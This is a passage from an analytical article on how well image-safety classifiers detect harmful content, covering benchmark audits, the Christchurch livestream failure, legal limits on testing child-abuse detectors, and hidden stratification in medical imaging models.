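Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made the broadest public comparison of image-safety filters, *UnsafeBench*. They used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The keywords covered eleven categories from a content policy OpenAI wrote for its image generator, DALL·E. After setting aside 2,786 pictures they could not judge, such as blurry ones, they had 10,146 left. According to the project page, 5,060 came from the web (1,832 unsafe) and 5,086 were AI-generated (2,216 unsafe).

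Three of the researchers labelled the pictures. Two judged each one independently, and the third gave an opinion when they disagreed. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure covers all 12,932 pictures they looked at, so some of the disagreement may have been about which pictures were unusable. Even so, people who had read the same definitions often disagreed, and a classifier's "error" on a disputed picture may be a reasonable judgement.

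Five of the eight classifiers were conventional. One of these, NudeNet, is a nudity detector trained on 160,000 labelled pictures. The other four use CLIP's image features. Q16 was trained on photographs rated as morally positive or negative, NSFW_Detector on web pictures, and MultiHeaded on AI-generated pictures. SD_Filter, which comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, compares each picture with a fixed list of sensitive concepts and has no labelled training set. The remaining three, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, were vision-language models. All eight are old by the standards of 2026, so their scores don't show how well the best current filters perform.

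The table gives F1 scores for six of the eleven categories. A dash means the researchers did not score the classifier on that category.

| Classifier | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Self-harm | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.533 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | – | – | 0.292 |
| SD_Filter | 0.785 | – | – | – | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.738 | – | – | – | 0.449 | – |
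| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.189 | 0.210 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.615 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.738 | 0.590 | 0.681 | 0.423 |

Qu and colleagues decided which categories each classifier covered by reading its documentation and examining its training data. They scored SD_Filter and NudeNet on sexual content only. Q16 covered nine categories but not sexual content, and none of the five conventional classifiers covered spam. Missing scores therefore mark categories a tool was not built to detect, and do not show how many violent pictures NudeNet would catch by accident. Researchers commonly run Q16 and NudeNet together and treat a picture as unsafe if either flags it. That pair had an F1 score of 0.665 across the categories it covered.

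Scores also varied between the categories that the classifiers covered. Classifiers that covered sexual or shocking content averaged close to 0.8 on each, while those that covered hate, harassment or self-harm averaged below 0.5 on each. These averages are not strictly comparable, because each category had a different set of classifiers. But GPT-4V, which the researchers tested on every category, shows a similar spread, from 0.847 for sexual content to 0.423 for hate.

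For each picture, two of the three prompts gave the vision-language models the definition of the relevant category, so the models only had to apply a rule, not work out which rule was relevant. They would not get this help on a platform. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) reused the collection without this help to make the test more realistic.

### What the scores for hateful images conceal

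Q16 had a higher F1 score than GPT-4V on hateful images, but it missed 30.6 percent of them, compared with 14.4 percent for GPT-4V. GPT-4V scored lower on F1 because it wrongly flagged 42.5 percent of the safe images, compared with 16.6 percent for Q16. Qu and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", which may have raised both GPT-4V's recall and its false alarm rate.

The F1 scores and error rates imply that the test contained slightly more than five safe images for every hateful one. At that ratio, about 43 percent of the images Q16 flagged were hateful, as were about 28 percent of those GPT-4V flagged. Both figures would be far lower on a platform where hateful images are much rarer.

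Both classifiers missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols, including a tattooed swastika and a widely shared antisemitic caricature. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often these appeared in GPT-4V's training data. The swastika is so well known that it is unlikely to have been missing entirely. Tattooed swastikas may have been rare in the data, or the model may have recognised the symbol but still not classified the picture as hateful. The audit did not prompt the model to describe the images, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

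### From photographs to AI-generated pictures

UnsafeBench also compares how classifiers perform on web pictures and AI-generated ones. For sexual content, three of the conventional classifiers did worse on the generated pictures, and MultiHeaded did better.

| Classifier | Labelled training pictures | F1 on web pictures | F1 on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | None | 0.833 | 0.727 |
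| NSFW_Detector | Web pictures | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real-world pictures | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated pictures | 0.692 | 0.815 |

Qu and colleagues see a shift between training and test images as a key factor, and the last three rows fit that explanation. SD_Filter fits it less well because it has no labelled training images. Its score must have fallen because of CLIP's features, its list of concepts or the test images themselves. LLaVA, used without any training for this task, rose from 0.674 to 0.866. Q16, trained only on photographs, did worse on generated images in five of its nine categories but better in the other four.

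The generated images shared on Lexica and the photographs also differ in subject matter and in the proportion that are unsafe, which changes F1 even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. The comparison therefore shows that scores depend on the source of the pictures, but not how much of the difference is due to missing training examples.

In a small follow-up, the researchers tried to vary artistic style or layout while keeping the content fixed. They made variants of photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, then removed those in which the content had changed, leaving 17 originals and 153 variants. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 were generally correct less often as the changes in style or layout became stronger.

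This is better evidence about cause than the comparison of whole collections, because each variant has a matching original. But it proves very little, because there were only 17 photographs, divided between sexual and violent content. A single photograph accounts for about 6 percentage points, and nine variants of one photograph are not independent tests. The score could not rise, because the researchers started with pictures that the classifiers had got right. The experiment also tests only covariate shift, in which a known harm looks different, so it does not show whether the classifiers would recognise a new kind of harm.

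### False alarms on harmless pictures

Two audits from 2024 measured false alarms, some of which may also come from gaps in the training data. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three nudity filters on art. The activist group Don't Delete Art supplied 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed, and the researchers added 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

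| Filter | Removed contemporary art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, released by the dating app Bumble, flagged the least art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is simply more permissive about nudity. They counted every flagged artwork as an error because they hold that platforms should not censor artistic nudity. A platform that bans all nudity would consider some of those flags correct. A platform had already removed each of the contemporary works in the sample, so filters would probably flag a smaller share of contemporary nudes in general.

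Riccio and colleagues then tested whether more examples of art would help. They trained the three filters further on WikiArt nudes and pornography, and all three then classified more than 95 percent of held-out pictures from these two groups correctly. But the filters did not improve overall on the removed contemporary works. The share passed as safe went from 65.3 to 64.3 percent for NudeNet, from 52.1 to 57.9 percent for OpenNSFW2, and from 78.5 to 57.9 percent for Private Detector.

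The researchers infer that visual information may not be enough to distinguish the contemporary works from pornography. But few of the images used for retraining resembled those works. Nearly half of the WikiArt nudes date from 1900 to 1950, whereas about two-thirds of the contemporary works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. Retraining may therefore have corrected errors only on the kind of art it covered.

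In a further test, CLIP was given the pictures and short category descriptions such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity", and it let through 84.7 percent of the contemporary works. It had no captions or other context, so the pictures must contain more useful information than the three filters extracted. Part of the gain came from leniency, however, as CLIP caught only 82.8 percent of the pornography.

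*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measured false alarms on everyday photographs of people. The study used about 11,000 pictures from each of two standard research collections, Google Conceptual Captions and MSCOCO, and a similar number of pictures without people as a control. It treated all the pictures as harmless.

A CLIP-based classifier distributed by LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, gave the most uneven results. It flagged only one of the 11,685 control pictures. In the Google collection, it flagged 18.5 percent of the pictures of women and 0.7 percent of those of men. The rates were 8.4 percent for people with lighter skin and 1.9 percent for people with darker skin, though the collection had about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin. The classifier flagged 12.3 percent of the pictures of people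 aged 15 to 29, 3.5 percent of those aged 30 to 64 and none of the 223 pictures of older people. Stable Diffusion's filter instead had its highest rate, 9.1 percent, for children under 15.

Leu and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of each picture most affected the filters' scores. The LAION classifier responded most to women's faces. In one picture, it did so even though a man with much more bare skin stood beside the woman. Stable Diffusion's filter reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

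Women do appear in a pornography filter's training data. A plausible explanation for the false alarms on women is that the harmful training pictures showed mostly women and the harmless ones included too few ordinary photographs of them, so the filter came to associate female faces with unsafe content. Leu and colleagues did not test this, and they leave the cause of several patterns open, including the high rate for children. They also did not measure false negatives, partly because collecting explicit material raises ethical problems, so their audit cannot show whether filters miss more harmful pictures of the groups with few false alarms.

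### Filters available in 2026

More recent audits have tested filters that services can use today. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) ran OpenAI's moderation model, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma on 1,500 AI-generated pictures that people had rated for five kinds of harm. The table gives recall at a threshold of 0.5. It also shows how well OpenAI's scores ranked harmful pictures above harmless ones (AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) and how closely the human raters agreed (kappa).

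| Harm | OpenAI recall | Rekognition recall | ShieldGemma recall | OpenAI AUC | Raters' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6% | 63.4% | 37.2% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 70.7% | 20.1% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Hate | 4.3% | 6.8% | 56.0% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.47 | 0.62 |

OpenAI's model missed 85 percent of the self-harm pictures and 96 percent of the hateful ones, but for different reasons. Its AUC for self-harm was 0.95, which means it nearly always scored self-harm pictures higher than other pictures. The model therefore had features that respond to self-harm, and an unseen category is a poor explanation for these misses. Most of the self-harm pictures scored below the threshold of 0.5, and a developer could catch many more by lowering it. For hate, the AUC was about what guessing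 would give, so no threshold would help.

OpenAI's model scores hate only in text and has no category for stereotypes, and ShieldGemma has neither category. For these harms, Giakoumoglou and colleagues used each model's highest score in any category to see whether it flagged the picture for some other reason. The low recall for hate and stereotypes therefore reflects the models' lack of an output for these harms in images, and can't be used to infer what was in OpenAI's training images.

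Rekognition has a label for hate symbols. The raters agreed that every picture it flagged as hateful was hateful, but it flagged only 6.8 percent of the pictures they considered hateful. One likely reason is that the raters counted more than symbols as hate. ShieldGemma performed worse than its recall of 56 percent suggests. Only 22.4 percent of the pictures it flagged were hateful, compared with the roughly 16 percent expected from flagging pictures at random.

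Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that developers trained these filters mainly on real photographs, which makes generated pictures harder to classify. This is an inference, because they did not test matching photographs, and OpenAI's training data do include some synthetic material. The audit also counted pictures as harmful when raters called them only mildly harmful, which may be a stricter standard than commercial filters are meant to apply.

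Another audit, *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), compared ShieldGemma 2 with the judgement of people outside the rich Western countries where most safety research takes place. Its 524 participants, at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, reported more than 26,000 generated pictures as harmful. ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.5 percent of these pictures as safe, scoring them below 0.5 in all three of its categories: violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

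Some participants reported harms that the model has no category for. In Nigeria, some objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft locally. Participants in Punjab mentioned pictures of a Sikh man smoking, which breaks a religious taboo.

Missing categories explain only part of ShieldGemma 2's failures. It passed 50.0 percent of the pictures reported for stereotypes and bias, which it does not cover, and 48.8 percent of those reported for violence, which it does. It did worst on sexually explicit pictures, another covered category, passing 85.5 percent of them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also found it weak on sexual content, where it ranked pictures no better than chance.

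Different standards may account for part of this. Participants flagged pictures of two people sharing an umbrella for "sexual intimacy", though few commercial policies would treat such pictures as explicit. The audit also included no harmless pictures for comparison. The model flagged half of the stereotype pictures although it has no category for them, so it may flag a large share of all pictures. In that case, its 51 percent recall on violence would be little evidence that it recognises violence.

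*Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers several media, not only images, shows why an audit needs harmless examples too. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general model, scored 80.3 for detecting harmful content but only 11.7 on a test of over-sensitivity, because it called so many harmless requests harmful. Its overall score, which takes such errors into account, was 32.3, compared with 91.9 for the leader, MiMo-V2.5. Two of the top three systems were general-purpose models with no special training for moderation.

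In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that strong general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, used as classifiers, missed between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual pictures in a large synthetic set.

### Rival explanations for a missed image

Wrong or debatable labels can make a filter look worse than it is, and the effect grows as filters improve. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined difficult benchmark pictures of ordinary objects. For the five most accurate of 103 models, 31 to 37 percent of errors were on pictures that two judges both considered mislabelled. The problem may be larger in harm audits, because deciding whether a picture is "hateful" or "harassing" is usually more subjective than naming an object. An auditor who studies only the pictures that a filter missed will also find a higher share of bad labels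 than in the whole collection, because a wrong label makes a correct verdict look like a miss.

In the 2026 audit of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, raters agreed least about hate and stereotypes, which were also the two harms that OpenAI's model and Rekognition detected worst. Ambiguity could contribute to both the disagreement and the poor detection. But the raters still agreed far better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.6, so ambiguity alone cannot explain why Rekognition correctly flagged none of the stereotype pictures.

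A filter can also seem unable to recognise unsafe images because it defines "unsafe" differently from the auditor. Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V about each picture with three prompts. When they asked only whether the picture was safe or unsafe, its overall F1 score was 0.61. Adding their definition of the category raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images raised it to 0.71. The model and the pictures were the same each time, so missing training images cannot explain the difference. At least some of the errors under the first prompt came from GPT-4V defining "unsafe" differently from the researchers.

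Qu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of missing examples. They trained new classifiers on 80 percent of UnsafeBench and tested them on the remaining 20 percent and on five outside collections, including SMID, the set of photographs rated for moral content that Q16's developers used.

| Classifier | F1 on UnsafeBench test pictures | F1 on SMID | Average F1 on five outside collections |
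|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with newly trained last layers | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.752 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4V, not retrained | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.830 |

On UnsafeBench's own test pictures, the trained LLaVA and CLIP classifiers both beat GPT-4V by a wide margin. On other collections, LLaVA's lead almost vanished and CLIP fell behind. Unfamiliar content could explain this, since those collections contain pictures that UnsafeBench's searches would not have found. Different labelling standards could explain it equally well. The classifiers learned what UnsafeBench's three annotators considered unsafe, along with what unsafe pictures look like, and this training helps less on a collection whose annotators used other criteria. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to remove one kind of harm from the training set and test on that kind under the same labelling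 rules.

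## Harms for which representative examples cannot be collected

Testing a filter on a harm withheld from its training data requires pictures of that harm. Some harms, such as mass shootings filmed by the attacker, are too rare to provide many. For others, mainly child sexual abuse material, many pictures exist but almost no developer may lawfully hold them.

### The Christchurch broadcast

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook Live from a camera on his helmet. Facebook's automatic systems did not flag the stream, according to the company's account the following week, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). People viewed the video fewer than 200 times while it was live, and none of them reported it. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes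 after it ended.

Rosen, a vice-president at Facebook, blamed a lack of training data. He wrote that a detection system needs many thousands of examples, and that Facebook had them for nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence in general, but not for this kind of video, because such attacks are rare. He added that some harmless videos look similar, and that if the system flagged thousands of video-game streams, reviewers could miss the real attack among them.

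The footage showed the attack from the gunman's viewpoint. Neil Potts, Facebook's public policy director, told British lawmakers in April that it "was a type of video we had not seen before", according to Futurism's *Training Day*. He also told Canadian members of parliament that such footage was very difficult for software to recognise and that Facebook now sent videos of this type to human reviewers, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

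On this account, the training data included this kind of violence but not this viewpoint, so the failure is closer to a covariate shift than to a missing category of violence. But a change of viewpoint can remove much of the evidence. The person holding the gun is out of the frame, and what remains looks like a video game. If Facebook's harmless training examples included many game streams, its classifier may have learned to treat this viewpoint as a sign of safety, as the hypothetical violence filter did with swimming pools. Facebook has not published anything that would show whether this happened.

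Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. The viewing figures came from Facebook's own records, and nobody outside the company could examine the classifier, its training data or the score it gave the video. The Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook’s Much-Touted Improvements to Remove Extremist Content Fail* cites a magazine profile, published the day before the attack, in which the company's technology chief praised how fast its AI could identify harmful content and how often it did so. Those claims didn't help outsiders judge the AI's recall, because the speed and number of detections don't show what share of harmful content it caught.

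Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen later disclosed allow a partial check of the public account. One of them, a review dated 27 June 2019, is the subject of Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*. In the review, Facebook's staff wrote that the stream had scored relatively low on the classifier for graphic violence. This supports the public account and makes it unlikely that the software raised an alert that someone overlooked. The review also states that the systems could detect violations only after five minutes of broadcast. This delay was a serious weakness, but it cannot explain why they missed a stream that lasted 17 minutes.

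The low score alone does not show what caused it. Facebook could have tested its explanation by scoring similar violence filmed from a bystander's position, or by retraining the classifier with first-person footage and changing nothing else. It did something close to the second. According to Gizmodo, the company collected police and body-camera footage, military videos and what the review calls "recreational shootings and simulations". Detection time then fell from five minutes to about 12 seconds.

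This is the best available evidence that missing examples were at least part of the problem. However, Facebook improved another detection tool in the same period, so the effect of adding examples cannot be isolated. Gizmodo does not identify the videos that Facebook used to measure the 12 seconds. If they included the Christchurch stream, the engineers tested their repair on the case that prompted it.

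### What staged footage can supply

In September 2019 Facebook announced that it would give body cameras to firearms officers of London's Metropolitan Police and use footage of their training exercises as further examples. The BBC's *Facebook to use Met Police videos to recognise shooters* quotes the company's admission that it "did not have enough" first-person footage of violent events, which is a weaker claim than having none. The officers train on land, on public transport and on water, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Firearms Officers Film Training For Counter Terrorism Initiative*. DIGIT reported that the footage would start to arrive in October, so it cannot have contributed to the 12-second figure in the June review.

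These exercises reproduce the viewpoint, the weapon and the way the camera moves, but not real victims or the panic of a crowd. They also introduce accidental features, so a network trained on them could learn to recognise police equipment or training buildings, just as the pneumonia detector learned to recognise hospitals. Mixing several sources, as Facebook did, makes any one of these shortcuts less useful in training.

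A developer must also decide how to label the staged videos. If the developer labels a video of a man shooting at targets for sport "violent" because it resembles an attack, the filter may learn to flag any gun seen from behind, including those in games. Labelling it "harmless" helps the filter learn to distinguish sport from murder but adds no new example of an attack. Facebook said that it wanted the police footage partly to avoid flagging films and games by mistake. Rosen said there were millions of live broadcasts a day. With two million, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 2,000 false alarms a day.

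Christopher Tegho, a software engineer who specialises in video, told the BBC that footage resembling a real attack could help, but that he did not expect Facebook to solve the problem soon. Gizmodo reports that Facebook's systems later failed to flag a live video of the shooting of David Dorn, a retired police chief, and another a few months afterwards in which a man shot his girlfriend. It also reports that a bomb threat stayed live for hours. These cases suggest that examples collected in response to one attack leave other gaps. They do not show that the new detector failed at its own task, because the shootings may not have been filmed from the attacker's viewpoint and a threat may contain no visible violence.

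Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. Suppose a company keeps five real attack videos out of training and its filter flags all five. A filter that catches only 55 percent of such videos would still flag all five about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Testing on a thousand staged videos would give a much more precise estimate of recall for staged videos, but recall for real ones may differ.

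Some of Facebook's other changes did not depend on the classifier. Users could now report violence or terrorism in a live video with one click, and people who had posted especially serious material received a 30-day streaming ban. Rosen rejected a television-style broadcast delay, arguing that it would slow down reports from viewers.

### Images that developers may not hold

The obstacle for child sexual abuse material is access. The UK government's database of this material, built from police investigations, holds millions of unique files, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A company that wants to train a filter cannot get a copy simply by asking.

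*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. In England and Wales it is an offence to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, including photorealistic computer-made images and, under a separate test, drawings and cartoons. US federal law also bans real material and much synthetic material. Mai and colleagues write that there is little research on how to apply these laws technically, partly because of the legal barriers to testing and partly because the work can harm researchers.

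Intimate images shared without consent pose a related problem. Such a picture is harmful because a real, identifiable adult did not agree to it, but consent is not visible in the pixels, so two pictures can look alike and have different correct labels. Mai and colleagues add that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated image must resemble a person to count as depicting them. More examples would not resolve either difficulty, because the correct label depends on facts that the image does not contain.

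Developers who cannot train on abuse images usually split the task between two components. One detects whether a picture is sexually explicit, and the other estimates whether anyone in it is a child. The first can be trained lawfully on adult pornography, and the second on ordinary photographs of people whose ages are known.

The European research project 4NSEEK built a forensic tool for police that scores files from 0 to 9 by combining the outputs of several components, including one that detects adult pornography and one that estimates age from faces. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, tested the pornography component, an existing classifier from Yahoo, on 3,000 pornographic and 3,000 other images from a research database of adult pornography. Its F1 score was 0.73, with a precision of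 0.78 and a recall of 0.74.

These figures don't measure recall on child abuse images, because the test contained none. They may not even measure recall on adult pornography. F1 for a single class always lies between precision and recall, and 0.73 is below both, so the published numbers are probably averages over the pornographic and harmless classes. The researchers were mainly interested in speed, and most of their experiments compare processors and operating systems. The study is sound for that purpose, but its title could easily lead readers to think the classifier was tested on child abuse images rather than on adult pornography.

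### Why two working detectors can fail together

Suppose the explicit-content detector catches 95 percent of adult pornography and the age estimator identifies 95 percent of the children in ordinary photographs. A system that needs both to respond might seem likely to catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of the target images. Its actual recall is

recall = Pr(E | T) · Pr(C | E, T)

where T means that the image belongs to the target category, E that the explicit-content detector responds and C that the age estimator responds. The developer has measured neither of these probabilities. Both 95 percent figures come from other kinds of picture. If the two probabilities on target images were 0.75 and 0.70, the system would catch 52.5 percent, and no test on lawful data would reveal the drop.

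When developers lawfully build a training collection from adult pornography, every picture of a child in it belongs to the harmless class. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) mentions that the harmless part of one widely used collection, Pornography-2K, includes young children among its difficult examples. An explicit-content detector trained on such data may therefore learn to treat signs of childhood as evidence that a picture is harmless.

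Suppose a hypothetical detector has a bias of −3, a weight of 5 for explicit content and a weight of −3 for signs of childhood, and each feature equals 1 when present. An explicit picture of an adult has a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. If signs of childhood are also present, the logit falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The detector would still correctly classify the adult pornography and ordinary family photographs in its test set, because its error would appear only on the combination that the developer cannot collect.

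Adding the outputs, as 4NSEEK's 0-to-9 score does in some form, can reduce the problem because a strong response from one component may make up for a weak one from another. But choosing a good threshold for the total still requires target images.

There are still good reasons to divide the task. Research on age estimation is well developed, and an investigator can see which component produced an alarm. Gutfeter and colleagues kept the division even though they had access to the real material through a partner.

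### A test on a hotline's data

Gutfeter and colleagues partnered with Dyżurnet, a Polish public hotline that receives reports of illegal content and may lawfully hold it. The researchers work at NASK, the research institute that runs the hotline, but they could not look at the restricted images, which the hotline's specialists had labelled. They sent their models to an isolated server, where the programs ran on the data, and received only aggregate results.

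The main collection had 7,688 images. The researchers sorted 4,918 into two explicit categories and the other 2,770 into a neutral one. The hotline had labelled nearly half of the neutral images as borderline. The researchers trained each network ten times on different splits, holding back about 20 percent of the images, and removed near-duplicates so that a network could not score well by memorising. The best design recognised explicit images with about 90 percent accuracy.

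They also trained the same design only on lawful substitutes, namely Pornography-2K and everyday photographs from the COCO collection. The table compares the results.

| Training images | Accuracy on hotline images | Accuracy on adult pornography test |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline images only | 89.57% | 74.47% |
| Adult pornography and everyday photographs only | 70.99% | 79.41% |
| All of these, ending with hotline images | 90.17% | 81.07% |

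Training on the substitutes lowered accuracy on the hotline's images by almost 19 percentage points. Because 64 percent of those images are explicit, a program that called every image explicit would be 64 percent accurate, and training on the substitutes improved on that by only 7 points. A developer who could test only on adult pornography would also have ranked the first two networks in the wrong order, preferring the one that did far worse on the hotline's images.

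Factors other than unfamiliar content could also contribute to the gap. Gutfeter and colleagues point out that the two collections define "explicit" differently and that Pornography-2K consists of video frames, many of them repetitive. They tried to reduce the difference in definitions by keeping only the pornographic frames that met their own standard. Some of the gap may still come from disagreement about labels, as in the outside tests of classifiers trained on UnsafeBench.

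Substitutes were more useful when added to real data, though the benefit seems to have come mainly from everyday photographs. The network trained only on hotline images wrongly flagged some ordinary pictures of people, and the researchers corrected these errors by first training it on a wider set that included COCO. Adult pornography added little. A network first trained on coarsely labelled hotline images and COCO reached 90.18 percent, and adding Pornography-2K barely changed the figure. A network first trained on only Pornography-2K and COCO reached 87.45 percent, lower than one with no extra training.

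Even this study does not measure how many child abuse images a complete system would catch. The explicit categories cover adults as well as children, and the researchers left age estimation to a separate component that they did not test. They report how often the network chose the right one of three categories, but not what share of all explicit images it flagged. In the hotline's data, boys made up only 3 percent of the people marked in the images and girls 45 percent, and one of the hotline's original categories had fewer than 50 images. The study does not report accuracy by age or sex, so a much lower recall for boys could go unnoticed.

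Because Gutfeter and colleagues tested their network remotely, they could not open the images to check for wrong labels, which they assume exist, or to study the images that the network missed. They also tried classifying each person in a picture separately. This was slightly less accurate, at 89.27 percent, but it showed which part of an image had triggered the classification, information they consider essential when researchers cannot see the data.

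### Who may test, and what

British law is moving towards allowing authorised testing, though mainly of image generators. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that existing law blocked companies from testing whether an AI system could produce illegal images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did, so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed. The government proposed a legal defence for testers it authorises, who would have to follow conditions on how they work and could be fined for breaking them.

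The resulting Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of its provisions took effect in June. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November that the testing defence was not yet operational. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that the children's charity NSPCC called for such tests to be compulsory when ministers first announced the plan.

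The memorandum defines the permitted activity as investigating whether a technology was made for creating prohibited material or could be used to create it. An authorised tester could presumably check whether an image generator's filter blocks prohibited output. The definition does not mention filters for uploaded images, so it may not allow a company to measure such a filter's recall on existing images.

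The United States has no comparable exemption at federal or state level, according to Mai and colleagues. Its newest federal duty also relies less on classifiers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, which can be done by hash matching. In Poland, an EU member, Gutfeter and colleagues relied on the hotline's authority to hold the material and had no right to view it themselves.

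These laws also limit how far synthetic data can help. Google generated training images for ShieldGemma 2, and a developer could do the same for lawful depictions of street fights or drownings. In Britain, generating an abuse image to train a filter is the same offence as generating one for any other purpose. In the United States, a purely synthetic image may be lawful if it depicts no identifiable child and is not obscene, but obscenity depends partly on community standards and artistic value. Mai and colleagues describe this as a judgement about context that nobody can make from the image alone. A developer therefore could not reliably keep a generated collection within the law.

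Where synthetic images are lawful, using them also carries a technical risk. A filter trained on generated images of harm and real photographs of harmless scenes can tell the two apart by detecting traces the generator leaves in its images. Developers can reduce this risk by adding harmless images from the same generator to the training data.

Pressure to use classifiers for new abuse images is nevertheless growing. Ofcom's December 2025 bulletin (reproduced in Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom Online Safety Bulletin December 2025*, 2025) proposed that certain services should use automated tools to detect new material where the tools are "accurate and effective". The measures of 16 November 2026 make this a duty, which Ofcom can enforce with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, as IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* reports. The Society for Computers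 & Law adds that Ofcom may also order services to use particular technologies that it considers effective, and will consult on this plan in 2027.

To judge effectiveness, Ofcom would need recall measured on real material, broken down by kind of image and by the age and sex of the children. The Polish arrangement is a workable model. Developers submit their classifiers to a body with lawful access to the material, and that body returns the totals. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, is one of the few organisations authorised to search for this material, and Ofcom (2026) has announced an agreement on how the foundation can assist it. A hotline's collection consists of what people report and investigators find, so recall measured on it could still overstate how well a classifier detects kinds of abuse image that are rarely reported or found.

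## Tests that expose missed categories before a filter is used

An ordinary test set can hide an unseen category behind a high average, and that average depends on how common the category is. Suppose a test set for the violence filter holds 1,000 harmful images, of which 980 belong to familiar kinds and 20 show drownings, which the training set lacked. The filter flags 97 percent of the familiar images and 10 percent of the drownings. If q is the share of harmful images that belong to the unseen kind, overall recall is

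R = (1 − q) · 0.97 + q · 0.10

When drownings make up 2 percent of harmful uploads, the filter's recall is 95.3 percent, which many teams would accept. If their share later grows to 20 percent, recall falls to 79.6 percent, even though the filter is the same.

A team that works to raise overall recall will also tend to leave the fault unfixed. Raising recall on the familiar kinds from 97 to 98 percent adds more to overall recall (0.98 points) than raising recall on drownings from 10 to 50 percent (0.8 points).

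### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in X-ray classifiers. A labelled class can contain unlabelled subgroups, which the paper calls "hidden stratification", and a model may do badly on some of them while its average performance stays high.

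One of their models detected collapsed lungs. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and found them in 80 percent of those showing a collapsed lung. The model had learned to rely on the drain, so it did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. The table lists this result and those from two other tasks.

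| Task and measure | Subgroup | All cases | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, AUC | With chest drain | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Collapsed lung, AUC | Without chest drain | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Hip fracture, recall | Subtle fractures | 0.981 | 0.900 |
| Hip fracture, recall | Cervical fractures | 0.981 | 0.911 |
| Abnormal bones and joints, AUC | Metal hardware | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Abnormal bones and joints, AUC | Degenerative disease | 0.91 | 0.76 |

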